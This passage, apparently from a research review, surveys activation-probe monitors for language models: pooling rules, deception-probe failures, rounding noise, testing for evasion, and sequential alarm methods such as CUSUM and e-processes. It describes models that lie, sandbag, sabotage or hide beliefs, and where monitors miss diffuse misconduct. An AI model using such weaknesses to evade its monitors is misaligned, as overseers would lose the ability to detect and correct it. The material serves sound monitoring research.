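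Kramár and colleagues chose the rolling-means attention probe because it was significantly better than the older designs and its results varied less than those of its closest rival. That rival was trained the same way but added up each head's maximum at test time, as MultiMax does. It missed 1.73% of long attacks and flagged 1.85% of harmless long prompts. An automated search through about 2,500 designs, starting from an attention probe, produced a relative of MultiMax that missed 4.76% and flagged 1.72%. The differences between these three probes weren't statistically significant, so the test is better evidence for this family of rules than for any one of them.

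The last row of the table shows that an attention probe can handle long inputs if its training data includes them. Including them made training 22 times as expensive. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens didn't fit in the training processors' memory, so training required constantly moving data in and out. The selected probe had similar error rates on long inputs after training only on shorter examples.

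The attention probe's weakness largely disappears when training and test texts are alike. Kramár and colleagues also compared the designs on public datasets covering subjects such as ethics and news, using Google's open model Gemma 2 9B. The attention probe was among the best, with a median AUROC of 0.975, against 0.969 for MultiMax versions. So a developer whose service handles only short conversations may have no reason to replace it.

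### Training the probe for the rule

A probe that works well with one way of combining token scores can work badly with another. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted probes for sentiment and truthfulness on the last token of a text and used the same weights to score every token. Taking the maximum score gave a lower AUROC than using the last token alone in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10 for truthfulness. The probes had not been trained on harmless tokens from the middle of a text.

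In a more extreme case from Google, Kramár and colleagues trained an attention probe and switched to MultiMax only at test time. It flagged 43.97% of harmless long prompts, compared with 7.76% for a probe trained with MultiMax. Switching isn't always harmful, though, since the probe that came closest to the one they selected also combined token scores differently in training and testing.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues adapted the training to a monitor that has to decide while the model is still writing. One of their two changes was sliding-window smoothing, which makes the probe's prediction at each token during training the average of the last 16 token scores. This trains the probe to respond to evidence that persists over neighbouring tokens. In use, they replaced the window with an exponential moving average because it requires storing one number instead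 of the last 16 scores.

The second change concerns the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Because each label covers a whole exchange, two exchanges can begin with the same harmless paragraphs but have different labels, if only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. An ordinary loss would penalize the probe for calling those paragraphs harmless in one exchange and for calling them harmful in the other, and so push its prediction towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues instead weighted the error at each token by

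wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σ exp(zₜ/τ)

where zₜ is the smoothed score and τ, here a temperature, was 1. A token with a smoothed score of −3 then counts about 400 times less than one with a score of 3. The probe can call the opening harmless at almost no cost, as long as it recognizes the harm when it comes. In a harmless exchange, the same weights make a confident false alarm very costly.

McKenzie and colleagues also use softmax weights, but they apply them to the token scores to get a single score for the whole text. Cunningham and colleagues apply the weights to the errors during training, and their monitor still produces a separate prediction at every token.

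Cunningham and colleagues tested the two changes on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They set each probe to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary conversations. Each change alone reduced the number of successful attacks, and both together reduced it most. The researchers scored the test exchanges with an exponential moving average, so the comparison is mainly about how to train a probe. They cut every exchange at 20,000 tokens, about a fiftieth of the length of Google's long prompts.

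### Concentrated and diffuse signals

On conversations of up to about 4,000 tokens, McKenzie and colleagues found nearly the opposite ranking to Google's. Attention, softmax-weighted and mean probes did best, and last-token probes did consistently badly. The researchers suggest that whether a conversation is high-stakes usually depends on all of it. The maximum and the rolling means did nearly as well as the best probes only on a set of medical dialogues, where a few specific words may have been enough to show that the stakes were high. Dilution occurred even in these shorter texts. For example, a request for instructions on harassing people got a lower score when it followed a request for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona.

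For text that a model writes itself, the best evidence comes from research on hallucination. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, Fujikawa and Sato (2026) had three models write long factual answers and trained detectors to find the answers with errors. Their main detector resembles MultiMax. It calculates 256 features at each token, takes each feature's maximum over the answer, and combines these maxima into a score. It had a higher AUROC than a version that averaged the features, for all three models and at both length limits.

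For Mistral-Nemo, the advantage grew from 8.1 to 12.1 percentage points when the limit was raised from 256 to 1,024 tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, it was only about 1 point at either limit. Fujikawa and Sato caution that length may not explain the change, because the longer answers also came from different instructions and had a different share of errors. For the largest model, they had only 35 wrong long answers to train on.

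Averages can still be the better choice for a model's own output. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tried to use one probe on several language models and compared a learned attention probe with a plain mean. The attention probe was consistently worse. After transfer to another model, the gap was largest on long responses. Balancing the harmful and harmless training examples reduced the gap but didn't close it.

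These results are consistent with the arithmetic. A maximum, or a maximum over short windows, suits a concentrated signal such as one dangerous request, while a diffuse signal that affects most tokens a little is better captured by a mean. Transcript length matters mainly because the wrong choice hurts detection more on longer transcripts.

A developer who doesn't know which kind of harm to expect can run several rules at once. In the example with 10,000 tokens, a monitor could use the mean, the maximum and the highest 100-token mean, each with a false-alarm rate of a third of a percent. The total false-alarm rate then can't exceed 1%, and the monitor detects at least 97% of each of the three kinds of harm. A related method called CUSUM keeps a running total that restarts whenever it falls to zero, so the developer doesn't have to choose a window length in advance.

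Baseline offsets affect these rules very differently. Offsets with a standard deviation of 0.1 hardly matter when harm raises 100 neighbouring scores by 1, but they make the mean miss most cases when harm raises every score by 0.1. Diffuse harm is therefore hard to detect even with the right rule.

The harm in Google's long prompts was always concentrated in a complete request inserted into unrelated code, which favours rules based on a maximum. Such rules would do worse against a model that spread its misconduct thinly over thousands of tokens. If the model raised each of 10,000 scores by 0.1, a rule using the highest mean over ten tokens, the window length in Google's selected probe, would detect only about 4% of cases at a 1% false-alarm rate. Kramár and colleagues also examined only inputs, and did not test whether a probe could flag a model's own response partway through.

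## How reliable are the token scores when nobody is trying to evade them?

Deception probes usually do well on text that resembles their training examples and much worse on other kinds of deception. Several tests suggest that a probe can learn to detect an instruction to lie, or disobedience, instead of the lie itself. Such errors harm a monitor that adds up token scores more than random noise does, because they shift many scores in the same direction. They can also give a harmful transcript a low score that looks like evasion.

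### A probe trained on two instructions

The usual starting point is *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), in which Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research built a probe for Llama-3.3-70B. They entered simple factual statements as the model's reply, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. The honest instruction was "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and the other replaced "honest" with "deceptive", according to *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026).

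The reply is the same in both cases, for example "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", so the probe can't learn from its words, only from how the instruction changes later activations. The researchers also left out the last five tokens of each reply so that the probe never saw whether the statement turned out true or false. This leaves few tokens to learn from. In a pair that *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reproduces, the probe reads 7 of 56.

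The monitor scores a new response by averaging its token scores. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported AUROCs above 0.96 on tests such as concealed insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly at a task). They also reported a detection rate of at least 96% at a 1% false-alarm rate.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and got a much lower detection rate. The published code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of single token scores, pooled over all the harmless responses, but the monitor compares that threshold with a response's mean score. When Cooney and colleagues used the 99th percentile of the mean scores instead, the detection rate on a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

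The direction of this change is surprising because a response's mean score normally varies less than the scores of single tokens, so the corrected threshold should have been lower and detection easier. One possible explanation is that some short harmless responses had high scores. These count as much as long responses in the corrected calculation, but contribute few tokens to the pooled-token calculation.

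Other probes also perform poorly at strict thresholds. One in *AgentDecept* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.979 for detecting falsification by AI agents, but it caught only 18.9% of cases at a 1% false-alarm rate.

Natarajan and colleagues also report that the original probe picked up accidental features of its training data and sometimes flagged completely honest responses. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence in research on misaligned AI, tested the released probes on falsehoods that deceive nobody. The model was sarcastic, gave "wrong answers only" as a game, played a medieval peasant, or translated someone else's deceptive line. The probes often flagged these responses, so they could raise many false alarms on a service whose users write fiction.

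### Other kinds of deception and other styles

Natarajan and colleagues tried the same training method on Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten sets of honest and deceptive responses. The mean AUROC was 0.689. Scores on individual sets ranged from 0.984, for straightforward lies that the prompt explicitly requested, to 0.374, for lies about well-known facts under pressure.

An AUROC below 0.5 means that honest responses tended to score higher than deceptive ones. In one example, the model had to choose between truthfulness and loyalty to Boeing. It told the truth, and the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. The researchers suspect that the probe flags honest answers when the model's role calls for a lie.

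The researchers trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and choices of tokens to find out what affected performance most. The wording of the instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variance in performance, the layer for 2.7% and the choice of tokens for 0.6%. Instructions about a specific kind of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure, raised the mean AUROC to 0.797. But the researchers tried every probe on each test set and reported the best result, so this figure is probably optimistic. A developer can't choose a probe that way for a kind of deception nobody has foreseen.

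The activations contain more information than these probes extract. Probes trained on part of a test set and tested on the rest reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. Some of that success may come from quirks of each set, but the result suggests that the training examples limit the probes more than the model does.

In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) reached a similar conclusion about writing style, using Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. On unaltered text, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998. They failed under eight changes of style and did worse on larger models. After Kumar added examples in several styles to the training data, the mean AUROC was between 0.979 and 0.983 on styles not included in training.

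Kumar also tested whether deception corresponds to a single direction in the activations. Probes limited to one dimension reached AUROCs of only 0.61 to 0.80, while probes with five or more dimensions recovered the signal. Deception therefore seems to be spread across many weak features, and the training examples determine which ones a probe uses.

New kinds of lie may be harder to cover than new styles. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained whole language models, rather than probes, to judge whether they had lied. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on others. Combining more datasets didn't help. Labeling errors may partly explain this, since about a quarter of the labels changed when GPT-5, a stronger model, checked them.

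### What the probes respond to

A probe trained on examples that differ only in their instructions could simply be detecting the instruction, although Natarajan and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that probes detect an intention to deceive. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tested this with inserted replies that made no claim about the fact in question, so none of them could be a lie. The probes still separated the deceptive instruction from the honest one. On replies that the model wrote itself, such probes did not rank lies consistently.

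*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) tested detectors on both requested and spontaneous lies. The detectors separated requested lies from truthful responses with an AUROC of 0.90 to 1.00, but the AUROC for spontaneous lies was only 0.53 to 0.72. This is a serious weakness in a monitor meant to catch a model that deceives on its own initiative, because the transcript then contains no instruction to lie. Only 271 of the smaller model's 2,979 deceptive test responses and 122 of the larger model's 2,928 were spontaneous, so an average over all deceptive responses would have largely hidden the problem.

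von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for other misleading cues. They had three models answer factual questions both as a normal assistant and as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. On Llama-3.3-70B, the two-instruction probe separated the assistant's true answers from the characters' false ones with an AUROC of 0.862. When the researchers placed both kinds of answer after the same character description, this fell to 0.438. Whether a flat-earther character is lying is debatable, but a probe that had learned to recognise falsehood should have passed this test.

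One of the cues was obedience. The researchers asked the model for 7 + 6 and told it to answer in square brackets. They compared "(13)", which is correct but ignores the format instruction, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. On questions like this the probe had an AUROC of 0.170, so it usually rated the correct answer as more deceptive. Nearly all the earlier probes they tested failed the same way.

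Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe that included examples whose instructions demanded a false answer, so that truth and obedience conflicted. It reached 0.976 on answers that followed the same character description. There are probably more cues to find, though, because an older probe on Gemma 4 31B did almost perfectly on all the tests for specific cues but scored only 0.171 on the shared-character test.

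A probe that relies on instructions, characters or broken formatting rules may add little to a monitor that reads the text, because all of these are visible in the transcript. The results in *Telling FIBS* are more encouraging, because its probes for sabotage and deception didn't need access to the model's written reasoning. The probes also worked when the model answered questions about itself, where a text monitor has nothing to check the answer against. False alarms may still be a problem in realistic use, and the paper concludes that using such probes to audit models before release requires a better understanding of the characters models adopt.

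### Larger models and models trained to lie

Cooney and colleagues tested four lie detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The models answered general-knowledge questions after one of 128 prompts, half of which encouraged honesty and half lying. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest responses not flagged, which is 0.5 for random guessing. The two-instruction probe had a median of 0.84, and all four detectors tended to do better on more capable models.

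The researchers then trained two of Alibaba's Qwen models to hide something. One version believed that the user was a woman. It used feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The model's written reasoning mentioned the belief, which is evidence that the denial was a lie rather than an error.

Across 13 such models, the probe's median balanced accuracy was 0.52, compared with 0.85 for prompted lies on the original models. The AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.75, so the scores still contained some information. A probe that reads the model's activation as it answers the question "did you lie?" reached a balanced accuracy of 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82, but its task was easier because the researchers had selected training examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

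These trained models are probably closer than prompted ones to a model with a hidden goal, but they aren't a perfect substitute. Cooney and colleagues trained them to imitate prompted examples of lying, and a model that learned to lie through ordinary training might have different activations.

### Rounding noise

The same model can produce slightly different activations for the same text, because computers round their results and the order in which a processor adds numbers can depend on how many requests it handles at once. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured how often this changes a probe's classification, using 768 probes and three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

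When the probes read the last token of the prompt, 0.076% of verdicts changed between runs. At the twentieth generated token, 2.8% changed, almost entirely because the two runs had produced different text. When two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, rounding can change which one the model picks, and the runs then continue differently. At most 0.15% of verdicts changed where the tokens matched at every position Khatri checked, compared with 12.9% at the twentieth token where the texts had diverged.

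Verdicts switched about equally often in each direction, with 6,671 going one way and 6,813 the other at the twentieth token. But Khatri's probes classified film reviews and spam, which is easier than detecting deception. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive because they often work with strict thresholds and less clear-cut cases.

A developer can remove most of this variation by saving the generated text and running it through the model again before scoring it. With the text fixed, rounding should change the scores very little, so a larger change needs another explanation.

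### Random and systematic errors in the sum

Rounding noise largely cancels in a sum, like other independent fluctuations. A systematic error has the same sign at most tokens, so its total grows as fast as the evidence of harm. The table adds both errors, with invented sizes, to the earlier example, in which harm raises each score by 0.1.

| Contribution to the sum | One token | 100 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
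|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 0.1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Ordinary fluctuation | ±1 | ±10 | ±100 |
| Rounding noise | ±0.01 | ±0.1 | ±1 |
| Systematic error | −0.05 | −5 | −500 |

At a single token, the systematic error is a twentieth of the ordinary fluctuation. Summed over 10,000 tokens, it is five times the fluctuation and cancels half the evidence of harm. The rounding noise is still negligible if its errors at different tokens are roughly independent. Khatri's probes read single tokens, so independence remains an assumption, but the rounding errors in the activations showed no consistent direction.

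The effect of a systematic error on the monitor depends on which transcripts it affects. If a new writing style lowers all scores by 0.05, the gap between harmful and harmless transcripts stays the same, and the developer only has to lower the threshold. But if scores fall only when the model lies while playing a particular role, lowering the threshold doesn't restore the lost evidence.

The worst case is a reversed signal, as in the responses where honest answers scored higher than lies. Suppose lying lowers each token score by 0.1 instead of raising it. With 10,000 tokens, the lying transcripts then average 10 standard deviations below the honest ones, so the monitor detects practically none of them, and longer transcripts make the error more certain.

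Averaging over many transcripts reduces baseline offsets but doesn't remove an error that all the transcripts share. If a probe misreads a model acting as a company spokesperson, its scores for a hundred conversations in that role will contain the same error.

### Telling an ordinary failure from evasion

An apparent lie may get a low score because the model suppressed the signal. The probe may also have missed the lie because it was spontaneous, because the model was playing a role, or because training had changed the model's activations. If the model believed what it said, the low score could be correct. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive or hide something, and found limited evidence that these models believed something other than what they said.

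To separate some of these causes, they also prompted the original Qwen model, without the extra training, to hide its belief about the user's gender. The two-instruction probe did no better than chance, with a balanced accuracy of 0.50, so training isn't needed to explain its failure on the trained models. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted model, so its lower accuracy on the trained models probably resulted from training.

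Even that isn't evidence of evasion, because nobody had trained these models against a detector. Teaching them the behaviour was enough to make the probe worse. To show evasion, a developer needs two models with the same training in the harmful behaviour, only one of which has a reason to lower its score. For each model, they measure the gap between the average token scores of harmful and harmless transcripts on similar tasks:

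effect of evasion = gap without a reason to evade − gap with a reason to evade

If the gap is 0.06 for a model without a reason to evade and 0.01 for a model with one, the effect is 0.05. Comparing harmful transcripts alone would be misleading, because the model with a reason to evade might score lower on everything. The two models' lies must also be similar, since that model might lower its score just by choosing different words.

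A newly trained probe provides a further check. *The Truth Was Never Gone* recommends reporting the old probe's results next to those of a refitted one before concluding that a model's internal representation has changed. If a probe trained on the new model's activations detects the lies, the information is still there and the old probe no longer reads it properly. Both ordinary training and evasion can cause this, so the developer still needs the comparison model.

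The comparison needs many transcripts. With 100 long transcripts in each of the four groups and a baseline offset of 0.1, the estimated effect has a standard error of 0.02. An effect of 0.05 would be 2.5 standard errors from zero, but detecting an effect of 0.02 as clearly would take about 625 transcripts per group.

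## When should the monitor raise an alarm?

A monitor that waits until a transcript is complete can't stop harm in progress, so many developers want one that can raise an alarm at any token. Repeating an ordinary test at every token causes too many false alarms. Sequential tests avoid this and usually need fewer tokens than a fixed-length test, but only if the developer knows how harmless transcripts score. Nobody knows this exactly, so developers usually have to set the alarm threshold from example transcripts.

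### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

Suppose harmless token scores fluctuate independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. After n tokens, a monitor divides the sum of the scores by √n and raises an alarm if the result exceeds 2.33. If it checks only once, at a length fixed in advance, its false-alarm rate is 1%. If it checks at every token from the 100th to the 10,000th, the rate is about 13%, because the result only has to exceed the threshold at one of those checks. The rate keeps growing as the monitor checks more tokens, and given enough text it would flag every harmless transcript.

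The rate grows slowly here because successive checks share most of their tokens. With n independent checks, each with a false-alarm rate of p, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

This is the formula behind Gao's figure of 40.1% for ten checks at 5% each. If the checks aren't independent, the false-alarm rate for a transcript can be anywhere from 5%, when all ten give false alarms on the same transcripts, to 50%, when no two give a false alarm on the same transcript. A developer therefore can't calculate that rate from the rate for a single check, and has to measure it on whole transcripts.

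### Wald's sequential test

In 1945 Abraham Wald published the sequential probability ratio test, which allows a decision after every observation. A monitor that uses it adds up the log-likelihood ratios of the tokens, which measure how much better each score fits a harmful transcript than a harmless one. It raises an alarm when the total reaches an upper threshold and clears the transcript when the total falls to a lower one. Otherwise it reads another token. For a false-alarm rate α and a miss rate β, the thresholds are approximately

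upper threshold = ln((1 − β)/α)

lower threshold = ln(β/(1 − α))

With 1% false alarms and 5% misses, these are 4.55 and −2.99.

At the upper threshold, a total of 4.55, the scores so far are 95 times as likely in a harmful transcript as in a harmless one. Since 95% of harmful transcripts reach this threshold, about 1% of harmless ones do. At the lower threshold, the scores are about 20 times as likely in a harmless transcript as in a harmful one. Since 99% of harmless transcripts reach it, about 5% of harmful ones do.

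In the running example, harm raises each score by 0.1 standard deviations, and a harmful token adds 0.005 to the total on average. Of the harmful transcripts, 95% end at 4.55 and 5% at −2.99, so the average final total is 4.18, which takes about 835 tokens to reach. This ignores overshoot, the amount by which the last token carries the total past the threshold, which adds about a dozen tokens. A fixed-length test with the same error rates needs ((2.326 + 1.645)/0.1)², or about 1,577 tokens. The sequential test stops sooner on harmless transcripts than on harmful ones, after about 582 tokens on average.

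Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error rates needs fewer tokens on average, if the observations are independent and follow the assumed distributions. But the saving is only an average, and the running total for some transcripts stays between the two thresholds for much longer than 1,577 tokens.

If harm raises the scores by only 0.05, each token provides a quarter as much evidence. A sequential test designed for this shift needs about 3,340 tokens, and a fixed-length test needs about 6,310. Correlation between neighbouring tokens also lengthens both tests. With the correlation of 0.9 from the earlier example, the sequential test that needed 835 tokens would need nearly 16,000.

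### Harm that starts partway through

Wald's test assumes that a transcript is harmful from the first token or not at all. An agent might work honestly for 5,000 tokens and then begin to sabotage the task, long after the test has cleared the transcript. Removing the lower threshold doesn't help much, because after 5,000 harmless tokens the total is about −25, and it would take roughly 5,900 harmful tokens to reach the upper threshold.

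CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, avoids this by never letting the total fall below zero:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Zₜ)

Here S₀ is 0 and Zₜ is the log-likelihood ratio of token t. The monitor raises an alarm when Sₜ reaches a threshold h. Zₜ doesn't have to be an exact log-likelihood ratio, as long as it averages below zero on harmless text and above zero on harmful text. For the coding agent's report, suppose the developer subtracts 0.5 from each of the invented scores.

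| | I | fixed | the | bug | and | all | the | tests | now | pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zₜ | −1.5 | 0.3 | −0.9 | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.1 | −0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Sₜ | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2.1 |

A plain total would end at −2.0. CUSUM ends at 2.1, the total for "tests now pass", because it has discarded the low scores before that phrase.

CUSUM never declares a transcript harmless, so it will eventually raise a false alarm. Statisticians describe it by the average number of harmless tokens between false alarms. To flag only 1% of harmless transcripts of 10,000 tokens, a monitor must average about a million tokens between false alarms. In the running example, this requires a threshold of about 8.4, and the monitor then takes about 1,500 tokens on average to detect harm after it starts. That is nearly twice as long as Wald's test takes, but Wald's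 test is given the point where any harm would begin.

### A guarantee that holds at any stopping time

A developer may not know in advance how long a transcript will be or when someone will want a verdict. The monitor can then use an e-process, which is a running measure of the evidence that a transcript is harmful. It starts at 1, never becomes negative, and averages at most 1 over harmless transcripts, whatever the stopping rule. The likelihood ratio is one example. An e-process is like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets at fair odds that the transcript is harmful, since no betting strategy makes a profit on average if the transcript is harmless.

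The monitor raises an alarm when the e-process reaches 1/α, which is 100 for a false-alarm rate of 1%. By Ville's inequality (1939), at most a share α of harmless transcripts will ever reach this value. If the monitor stopped as soon as the value reached 100, and more than 1% of harmless transcripts reached it, the average value at stopping across harmless transcripts would be above 1, which contradicts the definition of an e-process. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis testing with e-values*, describe the result as an extension of Markov's inequality, which gives the same limit for a single check at a fixed time.

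This lets the developer change plans. *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (Su, Wang and Zhao, 2026) mentions stopping after 1,000 tokens, or when the evidence drops below 0.1. The false-alarm guarantee holds under either choice, and it would also hold if the developer decided to let an agent continue for another day.

The table compares the four rules in the running example, ignoring overshoot. All of them assume independent scores and a known harmless distribution.

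| Rule | Average tokens to detect harm | What the 1% false-alarm rate covers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-length test | 1,577 | One check at that length |
| Wald's test | 835 | The whole test |
| E-process, alarm at 100 | 921 | Transcripts of any length |
| CUSUM, alarm at 8.4 | About 1,500 after harm starts | Transcripts of 10,000 tokens |

The first two rules miss 5% of harmful transcripts. The other two detect all of them if the harm continues long enough, but a real transcript may end first. After 1,577 tokens, the e-process has detected about 88% of harmful transcripts, compared with 95% for the fixed-length test. As *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) points out for medical trials, a test designed for a known schedule of checks can be more powerful than one that must be valid at any time.

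Part of the loss comes from the threshold 1/α, which is stricter than necessary when transcript length is limited. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows how to lower the threshold if the monitor commits to stopping by a fixed time. In the running example, a limit of 1,577 tokens would allow a threshold of about 84 instead of 100. This raises the detection rate by only about one percentage point, so most of the loss comes from checking at every token.

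Assuming the wrong distribution for harmless scores is a much bigger problem. In watermark detection, which Su and colleagues studied, the distribution of scores for unmarked text is known exactly, because the watermark's secret key generates the random numbers behind them. Nobody knows the distribution of an activation probe's harmless scores as precisely. If harmless tokens on a new kind of task averaged 0.05 instead of 0, as in the earlier example, an e-process calculated from the old distribution would flag about 64% of harmless 10,000-token transcripts instead of at most 1%.

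Baseline offsets have the same effect. If their standard deviation is 0.1, about 31% of harmless transcripts have an offset above 0.05. The totals for these transcripts drift upwards, and a test that ignores the offsets would eventually flag them all. A correct e-process would account for the offsets, but its evidence would then stop growing at some point.

### Sequential alarms on language models

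Itkin used CUSUM to detect the point at which a model starts to hallucinate. The test set contained 2,700 texts, 943 of them with at least one hallucination, and Itkin allowed each detector one false alarm per 100 tokens on average. The linear classifier mentioned earlier took about 31 tokens to react. A nonlinear classifier took 17.9, and adding CUSUM to it reduced the delay to 13.4. Combining CUSUM with the recurrent network reduced it further, to 11.5. Most of the improvement therefore came from better token scores, though adding them up also helped.

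These delays count only the hallucinations that a detector caught, and the fastest detector caught just 24%. When Itkin counted the delay for each miss as lasting to the end of the text, the average delay rose to between 56 and 66 tokens. The false-alarm rate was also lenient, since the texts were about 120 tokens long and a typical text without hallucinations would contain about one false alarm. Limiting false alarms to 1% of texts would require a rate per token about 100 times lower. By comparison, Lorden's bound, a theoretical limit on reaction time when false alarms are rare, suggests that an ideal detector with the same information would need about 1.3 tokens to react.

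Adding up signals can also help detect conversations that lead a model towards a harmful answer over several turns. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calculated a risk score at each turn from the activations of Qwen2.5-7B, converted it to log-odds, subtracted the average for harmless conversations, and added up the results with CUSUM. When the total was suspicious but still below the alarm threshold, a small additional network simulated how the conversation might continue. On three datasets, the alarm came on average 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the model complied.

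Yan and colleagues removed the system's parts one at a time to see what each contributed. Without CUSUM, false alarms on the largest dataset rose from 7.9% to 13.8% of harmless conversations, but the system also detected 93.8% of attacks instead of 88.7% and raised the alarm earlier. The researchers didn't compare the two versions at the same false-alarm rate, so the results don't show whether CUSUM helped by adding up evidence or just by making the alarm stricter. The conversations also averaged only about five turns, which gave CUSUM little to add up. A monitor that interrupts 7.9% of harmless conversations would be unusable on most services.

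In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which of an agent's attempts at a task would end in a wrong answer. A separate model, the verifier, scored the agent's work after each step. The researchers trained a classifier for each step to estimate the likelihood ratio from all the scores so far. Because this estimate isn't an exact e-process, they set the threshold from calibration data instead of using 1/α. They found the highest ratio in each successful calibration attempt and chose a threshold that few of these maxima exceeded.

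The next table shows results for questions from the HotpotQA dataset when the researchers allowed false alarms on 40% of successful attempts.

| Rule | Successful attempts flagged | Failed attempts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's score, no calibration | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, threshold based on Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
| Verifier's score, calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |
| Estimated ratio, calibrated threshold | 31% | 78% |

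The first rule far exceeded the 40% false-alarm limit, and the second exceeded it slightly, which Sadhuka and colleagues attribute to errors in the estimated ratio. Of the two rules that stayed within the limit, the one based on the ratio detected more than twice as many failures. It also raised more than twice as many false alarms, so part of its advantage may come from using more of the limit. A 40% limit makes sense for saving computation on attempts that will probably fail, but results at that limit are weak evidence about detection at the 1% or less that a safety monitor usually needs.

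*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) later got better results by raising an alarm as soon as one verifier score passed a calibrated threshold, without adding up scores. On mathematical problems, this detected about as many wrong solutions as the calibrated version of E-valuator at the same guarantee, and it raised alarms earlier, about halfway through the solution. The E-valuator version with the 1/α threshold exceeded its false-alarm limit on one of the two models, at limits of both 5% and 10%.

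In two datasets of conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers, E-valuator detected the most in one and the simple threshold detected the most in the other. The quality of the scores mattered more than the rule for raising an alarm. Detection was close to 100% with a verifier trained for the task but stayed below 80% with a general safety classifier. Schirmer and colleagues measured delay only on the cases that each monitor caught, so a monitor can look fast partly because it misses the cases that take longer to detect.

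These results don't contradict the arithmetic that favours adding up evidence, because the verifiers in these studies judged a whole step or the whole conversation so far, and one such judgment can be strong evidence. A single token score is not enough when harm raises each score by only a tenth of a standard deviation. None of the four studies tested a signal that weak over thousands of tokens.

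### Detection is different from early warning

A monitor that flags the right transcripts may still do so too late. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues tested this in *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) with probes for repetition loops, in which a model repeats itself until it runs out of tokens. Loops suit this test because people can mark the token where a loop begins. The researchers counted a response as flagged if the probe's score on any token exceeded a threshold, and they set each probe's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of healthy responses in a validation set.

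Almost all the probes separated looping from healthy responses very well by AUROC, but so did a useless rule that raised an alarm only when a response reached the maximum length. The probes differed more in how many of the 256 tokens before a loop they flagged. On the Apertus-8B model, a probe that also adjusted the layers below it flagged more than three times as many of these tokens as simpler probes with similar AUROCs. Much of that gain came from flagging the response long before the loop, and the probe's first alarm was only slightly more likely than theirs to come before the loop began.

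The median first alarm came 137 to 232 tokens before the loop on Apertus and Llama-3.1-8B, but after the loop had started on Mistral-7B. A developer who wants to interrupt harm therefore has to choose the probe by when it raises its alarms. De Negri and colleagues ranked 27 probes on the validation set. Ranking by AUROC only weakly predicted how much warning the probes would give on the test set (a rank correlation of 0.33), while ranking by early warnings predicted it closely (0.94).

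### How many harmless examples a threshold needs

A threshold can look safe by luck if the developer has few harmless examples. Suppose a developer uses the highest score among m independent harmless transcripts as the threshold. If a threshold has a true false-alarm rate above 5%, each harmless transcript has less than a 95% chance of staying below it. The chance that all of them do is less than 0.95ᵐ, which drops below 5% when m reaches 59. With 59 transcripts, the developer can therefore be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%. In general,

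m ≥ ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − false-alarm rate)

Both Gao and Sadhuka and colleagues use this condition. The required number grows quickly for the strict limits that busy services need.

| Highest acceptable false-alarm rate | Independent harmless cases needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These minimum numbers make the threshold very strict. A threshold set at the highest of 59 scores has an average false-alarm rate of only 1.7%, so the monitor misses cases it could catch within its 5% limit. With more examples, the developer can use a lower threshold at the same confidence. Gao could use the second-highest score with 100 cases and the twelfth-highest with 372.

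If a monitor checks at every token, its threshold should be based on the highest score in each calibration transcript. This threshold accounts for repeated checks, correlated tokens and baseline offsets, because they also affect the calibration scores, so it is more reliable than 1/α for an activation probe. But offsets raise the threshold, which makes the monitor miss more weak cases.

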